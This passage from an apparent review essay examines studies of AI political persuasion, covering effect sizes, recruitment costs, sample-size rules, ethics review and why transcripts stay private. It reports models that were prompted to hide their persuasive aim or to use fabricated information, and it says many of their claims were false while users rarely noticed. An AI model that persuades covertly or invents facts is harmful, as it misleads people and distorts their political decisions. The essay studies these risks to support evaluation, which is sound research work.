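How much the fading matters depends on the persuader's goal. A campaign can hold its conversations in the week before a vote, so that most of the effect would still be present when people vote. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor has lost interest in the cause six months later. But someone who wants a shift in a country's opinion on immigration to last for years would have to reach the same people repeatedly. Neither AISI study tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

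### Paid volunteers

Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the paid Prolific users in the *Science* study do not represent the UK population, but they do not think this limits the findings much. They point out that the census weighting made no real difference to the results. They also cite replication studies by the political scientist Alexander Coppock and others, in which effects measured on online workers correlated strongly with those from the same experiments on nationally representative samples.

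Census weights can correct only for age, sex and education here, not for a willingness to argue about politics with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues compared conversations with Prolific participants to those with people who had clicked on an advertisement on Meta's platforms. The Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage.

A strong correlation between samples is also better evidence of which method works best than of how well it works. In the *Science* study, the prompt that told models to argue with facts moved opinion by 10.60 pp and the basic prompt by 8.34 pp. If people outside the survey moved only a tenth as far, the figures would be 1.06 and 0.83, and the fact-based prompt's effect would still be 27% larger. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues expect relative effects to carry over even if absolute ones do not.

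That expectation is reasonable for comparisons between similar conversations, such as those with two models that write equally long replies. It is less reliable when one method requires more effort from the reader. The AI's lead over debaters seems to depend on long, fact-filled messages, which people who are not being paid may skim or abandon. A short, friendly message could therefore be more persuasive than a dense one outside the survey, even though it was less persuasive in the survey.

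The researchers point out that participants in the *Science* study could leave after two turns without losing their fee, yet stayed for seven on average. This shows that people found the conversations interesting enough to continue, but not how many would have started one without being paid.

### The cost of getting someone to talk

Chen and colleagues built their framework around that gap. They took from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that persuasion has two steps: a person must first receive a message and can then accept it. Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because the researchers have already paid for the first. The two steps multiply:

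people persuaded = people reached × share who take in the message × effect on those who do

In their experiments, AI showed no advantage in the second step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved opinion about as much as the teacher's video. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, a newer Claude model did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and slightly worse on the finer of two measures.

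For the first step, the team bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to talk with a chatbot. One version offered a $1 reward, and of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages. A video advertisement that viewers cannot skip does not depend on people choosing to take part, but they watch it far less attentively than they would in an experiment. The team therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

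Suppose a campaign reaches one million people with a chatbot and one million with a video. The table uses Chen and colleagues' survey figure of 5 points for the lasting effect of each.

| | Chatbot, with a $1 reward | Video, at 1% of its survey effect | Video, at 14% of its survey effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the advertisement | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People who take in the message | 8,845 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
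| Effect on each of them | 5 pp | 0.05 pp | 0.7 pp |
| People persuaded | 442 | 500 | 7,000 |
| Cost per person persuaded | about $73 | $100 | about $7 |

If the video keeps only 1% of its survey effect, the chatbot has a hundred times the video's effect on each person who takes part. But so few people take part that the two methods persuade about the same number.

Chen and colleagues report that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary advertising. The lowest figure is for paying people on Prolific to talk, and the highest is for advertising on Meta without a reward. These figures depend on assumptions that favour the chatbot. The team used the lowest of 12 expert estimates for the video ad and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full survey effect. With the median estimate, the video ad costs about $7 per persuaded voter, a tenth of the chatbot's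 cost. The ad would also cost less at Google's listed price of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views than at the $50 that campaign professionals reported for the 2024 election. Chen and colleagues chose these assumptions to avoid understating the threat from AI, and still concluded that it was not substantially greater than the threat from existing methods.

Their word "voter" also overstates the result. The 5 points are a change in the share of people who agree that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state tuition, and few people would change their vote over that question alone.

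By the same arithmetic, doubling the chatbot's effect to 10 points would persuade 884 people out of the million, while raising the share who take part from 0.88% to 10% would persuade 5,000. If 0.88% of people took part in AISI's conversations, an immediate effect of 12.9 pp on those who talk would be an average shift of about 0.11 points on the 100-point scale among everyone who saw the invitation. In the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for mass persuasion, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each of them.

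But advertising is only one way to start a conversation. Campaigns in the US send billions of text messages each election cycle, and replying to a text takes less effort than clicking through to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues' 0.88% comes from one university's advertisements on one company's platforms, and other approaches could do better or worse.

### People who ask a chatbot about politics

Hundreds of millions of people already talk with chatbots every week, and nobody has to pay to get their attention. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, a team mostly from AISI, studied this kind of use in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2026.

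The researchers first surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. Among people who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. They estimated that this was up to 13% of eligible voters. Asked separately about their sources of political information, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television.

They then ran an experiment with 1,147 people from Prolific. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 on a seven-point scale. Each participant then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again. The two topics they did not research served as a comparison.

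Research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. This gain was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (0.19 to 0.32). Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by only 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots and search inform people to the same extent, which is slightly stronger than their data allow. They decided in advance to treat any difference within ±0.05 as negligible. The usual rule for claiming equivalence requires the whole interval to fall inside that range, but theirs extends beyond it on both sides. Chatbots are unlikely to be much worse than search, but the gain from using them could still be about a third smaller.

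Doing research also moved people's political views somewhat towards progressive positions, and the shift was about the same whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, GPT-4o received one of three prompts: a default prompt, a prompt to agree with whatever the user already believed, or a prompt to argue for a randomly chosen side. The two special prompts changed people's beliefs no more than the default did (difference 0.03, −0.06 to 0.12). This result at first seems to contradict the *Science* study.

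One probable reason is that the experiment mainly measured belief in factual statements, not agreement with a policy. Another is that a random side would push some people towards the truth and others away from it, so the average could hide movement in both directions. Participants had also come to look something up, which may have made them less open to an argument they had not asked for. The experiment is a good test of what happens when people research a topic with an ordinary chatbot, but a poor test of what a determined persuader could do.

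Other research on learning from chatbots has had mixed results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments in the US, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and on most measures about as much as people who used Google. In a preprint by Jaidka and Furniturewala, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, people who used a GPT-4o chatbot reported learning more but were worse at recognizing misinformation.

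According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". This is a fair conclusion for the models and election studied. But Luettgau and colleagues note that they tested no chatbot known for strong political bias, so their results may understate the effect of such a chatbot.

People also rarely use chatbots for political argument. In a large set of real conversations, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' political messages were for seeking information, writing or working with documents. But a biased chatbot could still influence people who ask it for information, and they may be less on guard than people who expect an argument.

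### How large is the threat?

In a commentary that *Science* published alongside the AISI study, the political scientist Lisa Argyle describes AI as "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader about the average political issue" (Argyle 2025, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*). She points out that the average effect of a US political campaign is often zero. People hold some attitudes, such as party loyalty and choice of candidate, much more firmly than their views on specific policies.

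Her main evidence is separate experiments by Lin and colleagues, who had AI models argue for candidates in national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. The effects were several points smaller and less consistent than for policy issues, and smallest in the polarized US. The models improved opinions of a candidate only among people who had opposed that candidate at the start.

The expert-human study has since weakened the first half of Argyle's judgement, because AI beat highly skilled people in text conversations. But those conversations were about policies too, so her point about votes still holds. She also regards political decisions based on fabricated information as a fundamental threat to democracy, and notes that between 15% and 40% of the models' claims in the AISI experiments were probably false, depending on the model.

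Research on advertising supports the doubts about the size of the effects. In 2020, Coppock and two colleagues analysed 59 randomized experiments on political advertisements and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. If AI is only as persuasive as an advertisement, as Chen and colleagues found, campaigns gain little from it.

Newer models seem to do better than that. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tests seven recent models on two issues, with arguments for both parties' positions, and reports that the models beat standard campaign advertisements. Their effects were much larger when they argued for the Democratic position. This partly answers Chen and colleagues' finding, but only for the second step of persuasion, and it doesn't change the cost of getting someone to talk.

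Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued since 2023, in work with the psychologist Hugo Mercier and others, that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Hackenburg and colleagues partly accept a related argument that other researchers make about attention. Limited attention and settled opinions have always made it hard to change many minds for long, and AI does not obviously remove either obstacle.

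Those who expect a larger impact reply that attention will become easier to get. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from a US think tank, predicts that AI agents that talk and text will become core infrastructure for campaigns. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use and trust chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies could influence opinion by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Such a company would not need to advertise, because its users start the conversations.

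The sceptics have the better evidence about campaigns that must persuade strangers to open a chat window, because few people accept, the effect fades, and opponents can use the same tools. Their evidence is weaker for an assistant that people already consult every day. The political-knowledge study tested a single short session with chatbots that were not strongly biased, and the AISI persuasion experiments tested conversations that most people would never start. Neither measured how a slanted assistant would affect the opinions of someone who asked it about the news every week for a year.

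### Evidence from the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns have begun to use AI for two-way conversations with voters. In the expert-human study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a July 2026 NPR report on AI in political text messages and a case study by the company Convos on the Wisconsin Supreme Court election. They also cite Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of AI linked to covert influence operations.

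These reports are evidence that people are deploying such systems, but they are weak evidence of how well the systems work. A company's account of its own product is not an independent test. If a campaign texts its most likely supporters, many of them will vote for its candidate whether or not the texts had any effect. In 2025, Luettgau and colleagues wrote that field data linking chatbot use to people's later attitudes and behaviour were extremely sparse, and the reports from this year's campaigns do not fill that gap.

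A May 2026 poll gives a better idea of how many voters might be exposed. Of the 1,892 registered US voters surveyed for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% said they planned to get political information from chatbots, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to say so. Some may not follow through, but even half that share would be far more than the 0.88% who answered Chen and colleagues' advertisement. Many more voters will probably see AI-written summaries at the top of their search results.

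Researchers could measure persuasion directly during the November midterm elections. A campaign could randomly assign voters to get texts from an AI, texts from a volunteer or no texts. US states record who voted, so researchers could compare turnout across the three groups without surveying anyone, and could include people who never replied to the texts. Finding out whom people voted for would still require a survey, but researchers could send it weeks later under another name, so few voters would connect it with the texts.

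## What the studies offer as a way to measure influence on people

Other researchers can copy the method used in the AISI experiments, which measures how far a conversation changes what people think or do, compared with a conversation that does not try to persuade them. This costs more than asking people how convincing they find a text, but a well-prepared team could probably test one new AI model in a week or two. The method is good for comparing how persuasive two models are, but much less useful for deciding whether either is too persuasive to release. Outsiders also cannot check all of the results, because AISI keeps nearly all the transcripts private.

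### The parts of the method

Each part of the design prevents a particular mistake.

| Part | Example from the AISI studies | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | The team filed a plan for each experiment in the *Science* study | Trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked |
| Random assignment | Chance chose the issue, the model and the prompt | Crediting a model for the kind of people who chose to use it |
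| Control conversation | A chat about pets, phones or working from home | Counting drift in people's answers as persuasion |
| Many issues and prompts | 697 issues and eight strategies | Treating a quirk of one topic or wording as a general result |
| Uniform post-training | The same chat training for ten open models | Crediting scale for a company's post-training |
| Paid human baselines | Debaters with prizes and time to prepare | Claiming that AI beats people after testing people who were not trying |
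| Behavioural outcomes | Signing a real petition | Assuming that a change of opinion leads to action |
| Delayed follow-up | A second survey up to ten months later | Treating a brief change as a lasting one |

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable if more people drop out of one than another. In Study 2 of the *Science* study, 4.9% of those assigned to GPT-4.5 dropped out before giving a final opinion, compared with 1.5% of the control group. When Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, GPT-4.5's persuasive effect fell from 11.42 to 10.95 pp. This drop of 0.47 pp is small, but some of the differences between models are no larger.

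The experiments also provide little evidence on whether AI can persuade people to support a particular politician, because the researchers left out topics about individuals. They took 611 topics from the polling company YouGov and used GPT-4o to remove these, along with topics that were irrelevant to British politics or too specific to Britain. They then added 360 positions written by GPT-4o, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, and cut the combined list of 744 to 697 by hand. With so many issues, no single one can have much influence on the average.

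The choice of human opponents can change the size of a result even when the AI stays the same. The AI's lead was twice as large over random members of the public as over coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting to stop people from submitting a chatbot's replies, which would have turned the experiment into a contest between two AI systems.

Online studies also have to screen out inattentive people and automated accounts. Participants in the *Science* study first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and GPT-4 rejected incoherent answers. The political-action study used an automated bot check and an attention question. Someone who uses a chatbot to write their answers could still pass such tests.

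A manipulation check, which tests whether a model did what its prompt told it to do, is also worth copying. Without one, a strategy might appear to fail when the model had never used it. In the political-action study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect, such as emotion, regret or a concrete plan. Each strategy generally scored highest on its own intended effect. The check relies on participants' impressions, though, so it is weaker than having someone read the conversations.

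### Cheaper ways to measure persuasion

The simplest alternative is to ask people how convincing or informative they found a text. This can work for opinions, but in the petition experiments, the amount people said they had learned did not predict how many of them signed. Ratings can also favour the less persuasive speaker. Most of the audience found IBM's Project Debater more enriching than its human opponent, but opinion moved towards the human's side.

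Ratings are even worse at detecting falsehoods. In the expert-human study, persuadees said whether they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. A safety test that relied on users to report when a chatbot had misled them would miss most cases.

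Another option is to replace the human audience with an AI model. In one of the training experiments described earlier, Qwen3-14B played the persuadee, and the trained persuader won full acceptance from it in 52.5% of conversations. This result may not apply to people, who have experiences and loyalties that the model lacks and can get bored and leave.

The reward model in the *Science* study is a better AI judge because the team trained it on 56,283 conversations with real people. Even so, the team needed experiments with people to measure how much its choices increased persuasion. The gain was 2.32 pp for two open models but only about 0.63 pp for models that companies had already post-trained. Training such a judge also takes thousands of human conversations, so it saves less work than it seems to.

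### How many people a test needs

A company could also run a smaller experiment of its own with real people. Whether it is large enough depends on the difference it needs to detect. For a comparison between two equal groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people in each group = 16 × s² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference to detect, and s is how much people's final opinions vary after adjusting for their starting opinions. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The *Science* study compared the two versions of GPT-4o with about 5,300 people per version, and the width of the confidence interval implies that s is about 15.5 points, which is the value the table uses.

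| What the test should detect | Difference | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a typical model persuades at all | 8 pp | about 60 |
| The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o | 3.5 pp | about 310 |
| A one-point gap between two models | 1 pp | about 3,800 |
| The effect of personalization | 0.43 pp | about 21,000 |

Personalization means giving the model data about the person it is talking to, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 0.43 percentage points on average (0.22 to 0.64) and that no method added more than one point, although many people fear that it will make AI far more persuasive. A test with a few hundred people could not have distinguished an effect this small from zero, and might by chance have shown a large effect in either direction.

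Google DeepMind's experiments on harmful manipulation are an example of a developer's own test. They had 10,101 participants across nine experiments, or about 1,100 in each. On AISI's opinion scale, an experiment of that size with two equal groups would have a margin of error of about ±1.8 percentage points. That is small enough to show easily that a model persuades people, but too large to rank two similar models reliably. However, DeepMind recruited in three countries, while AISI recruited only in the UK for its three studies.

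### Time and money

Testing AI models on the public is fairly quick. Hackenburg and colleagues collected data from 8,000 people in six days for their first petition experiment, and from 9,950 people in under two weeks for their second. The *Science* study needed about 14 weeks of data collection spread over five months, partly because the team had to finish Study 1 before it could use the conversations from it to train the models for Study 2. Study 3 began on 17 April 2025, only three weeks after the date of the newer GPT-4o version it tested.

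Publication takes longer. The preprint appeared in July 2025 and the *Science* article in December, when that version of GPT-4o was eight months old. Models also change while a project is running. In the six months between the two petition experiments, the team dropped GPT-4o and replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models from the same companies, so only two of the original five took part in both. A published figure for a particular model is therefore usually out of date, although findings about which prompts or training methods work may hold for longer.

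Human baselines make a study slow and expensive. Fieldwork for the expert-human study lasted seven months. The researchers needed time to run the tournament, let the debaters prepare and get persuaders and persuadees online together. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as the Prolific pool, the timetable and the budget allowed, rather than calculating in advance how many they needed. They aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each human group.

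The published pay rates give a rough idea of what the elite debaters cost in Study 1:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Research before the study | 56 debaters × 8 hours × £30 | £13,440 |
| Time in conversation | 1,030 conversations × about 14 minutes at £30 an hour | about £7,200 |
| Bonuses per conversation | 56 debaters × about £159 | about £8,900 |
| Prizes | £1,000 + £750 + £500 + £250 | £2,500 |
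| Total | | about £32,000 |

That is about £31 per conversation, excluding the time debaters spent waiting for a partner and the persuadees' pay of about £12 an hour.

A study that includes training needs computing power too. The *Science* team used Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer at the University of Bristol. Many university groups could replicate the conversations and the control group much more easily than the uniform post-training of a 405-billion-parameter model.

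### Could a study inform a release decision?

Time and money would not prevent a developer from testing a model this way before release. To find out whether a new model is at least one point more persuasive than its predecessor, the developer would need about 3,800 people for each model and perhaps 1,000 for a control group, 8,600 in all. If each session took 15 minutes at £12 an hour, participants would cost about £26,000, plus recruitment fees. The first petition experiment suggests that the developer could recruit them in about a week. However, letting thousands of strangers use an unreleased model could lead to leaks, which a company might care about more than the cost.

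Repeating such tests for every model would be harder. The 42,357 different people in the *Science* study would be enough for only five tests before anyone had to take part twice. People who have already argued with several chatbots in surveys may also react differently from those who have not.

The test should measure the model at its most persuasive, since anyone misusing it will look for the setup that works best. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated this by combining everything they had varied, including the model, prompt, personalization and post-training. They trained a statistical model on part of the data to predict which combinations would be most persuasive, then used it to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects from data not used in training. Picking the conversations in which people moved furthest would have exaggerated the effect, because some of those people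 would have moved for other reasons. The average effect in the 500 conversations was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 across all the conversations in the analysis. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2.

Even a precise result would not show whether a model was safe to release. None of the three studies sets a level at which a model would be too persuasive, and it is hard to see how they could, because the harm also depends on how the model is used. An effect measured at 8 pp in a survey could do more harm in an assistant with hundreds of millions of users than an effect of 16 pp in a system that few people talk to about politics. A developer could more easily set a relative rule, such as requiring extra safeguards for any model more than 2 pp above its predecessor. It would have to set the rule before seeing the result.

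A single test before release would also miss the effects of later updates. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same name differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 pp, so a developer would need to test major updates as well as new models. An open model would have to be tested with persuasion training added, because anyone who downloads the model can add it and the developer cannot withdraw the model once it is released. A follow-up after a month would rarely fit into a release schedule, but asking participants to sign a petition or donate takes only a few extra minutes and would show whether the model can get people to act.

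In its article on the *Science* study, AISI argues for monitoring persuasion in future models and for robust evaluation standards, but it does not propose a threshold. Its experiments could inform such standards, though for now they are better suited to showing developers that a model has become unusually persuasive than to showing that it is safe.

### Review and consent

Experiments that try to change the political opinions of thousands of people need independent approval. Three bodies approved the *Science* study: a research ethics committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a research assurance board at AISI, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's committee on experiments with human subjects. Oxford's committee and AISI's board approved the expert-human study. For the political-action study, Hackenburg and colleagues name only AISI's board. Participants in that study gave their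 names and email addresses to real campaigns, though the researchers did not store those details themselves. An outside committee would have been most useful there, because AISI was both running the research and approving it.

All participants gave informed consent, but they were not told everything. The consent form in the *Science* study explained that they might talk with an AI model. In the expert-human study, participants were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine, and in the petition experiments the models were instructed to hide their aim. The researchers had good reason to withhold this information, because full disclosure beforehand would have changed what they were trying to measure. In the independent experiment that showed people the chatbot's instructions, the shift in opinion halved.

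The researchers debriefed participants at the end instead. The debrief did not fully undo the persuasion, since more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The researchers also could not tell participants in Study 1 which of the claims they had read were false, because the automated checking of the models' claims began in April 2025, almost three months after that study ended. The team validated this checking against two professional fact-checkers. In Study 2, the team assigned about 1,900 people to a version of Llama3.1-405B that had been told to use fabricated information.

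These harms are probably small for one person in one conversation, and the experiments are useful partly because they show what undisclosed persuasion can do. But researchers could easily improve future studies by sending each participant a list of the claims that turned out to be wrong, since an automated checker already reviews them.

### Why the transcripts are private

For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues published the aggregated data, analysis code, prompts and full list of issues, but withheld the conversations to protect participants' privacy. For the expert-human study, they explained that AISI does not allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties, because transcripts often contain personal data and because those labeled with how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train persuasive models. They released 24 of the 18,978 conversations as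 examples.

The second reason is strong because, in the *Science* study, the reward model that made small open models more persuasive learned from this kind of data. By the rough estimate given earlier, another group would have to pay participants about £84,000 to collect as many conversations. Publishing the conversations would remove most of that cost for everyone, including people running covert influence campaigns. However, the reward model added only about as much persuasion as a well-written prompt, so the data would not greatly increase what a campaign could do.

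Keeping the conversations secret also limits what other scientists can check. The researchers' main explanation for AI's advantage is that it makes more fact-checkable claims, which they used AI systems to count. Outsiders have the counts for the expert-human study and can repeat the regressions, but they cannot recount the claims or see what the software treated as a claim. They also cannot test other explanations, such as that the AI flattered people or answered their objections better. If a later study fails to find the same effect, nobody outside the team will be able to compare the two sets of conversations to find out why.

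Outsiders can still compare the published analyses with the plans the researchers filed, rerun the code, and see how the estimates change under different assumptions. They can also repeat an experiment with new participants, using the published prompts and issues. This is the best test of whether the effect is real, though not of why it occurs. By then, companies may have withdrawn some of the original models.

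AISI could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy without publishing everything. It could remove personal details from some transcripts and release them without the opinion scores. Leaving out the scores would make the transcripts much less useful for training. Or it could let approved researchers read the conversations on a secure system that prevents copying, as some statistics offices do with confidential records. Its present policy appears to rule out both.

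### Who has used the method

The clearest case of another team using AISI's materials is Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on showing people a chatbot's instructions. They reused the *Science* study's fact-based prompt and some of its issues, and the chatbot again changed opinions substantially. This shows that a separate team can get a large effect with the published materials, but it does not confirm the size of the original average, because they picked issues on which persuasion had worked relatively well.

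AISI has reused its own methods more than anyone else has. The expert-human study took its information prompt from the *Science* study and its fundraising prompt from the political-action study. A team mostly from AISI also used random assignment to compare chatbots with search engines as sources of political knowledge, which shows that the approach works for questions other than deliberate persuasion.

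Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments and the 2026 comparison of seven leading models on two political issues also measure how AI affects real people, but this similarity is not evidence that either took the idea from AISI. Randomized experiments on persuasion are much older than chatbots. Chen and colleagues published their work on the cost of AI persuasion before the *Science* study appeared, and AISI's researchers cite it.

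AISI also borrowed methods from other researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their random laypeople under the scheme Schoenegger and colleagues had used in an earlier contest between AI and paid members of the public, so that the results would be comparable. The clicking task in the political-action study came from Della Vigna and Pope's research on what motivates effort. Shared tasks allow the same kind of comparison, and a developer could compare its own results with AISI's by using AISI's prompts, issues and opinion scale.
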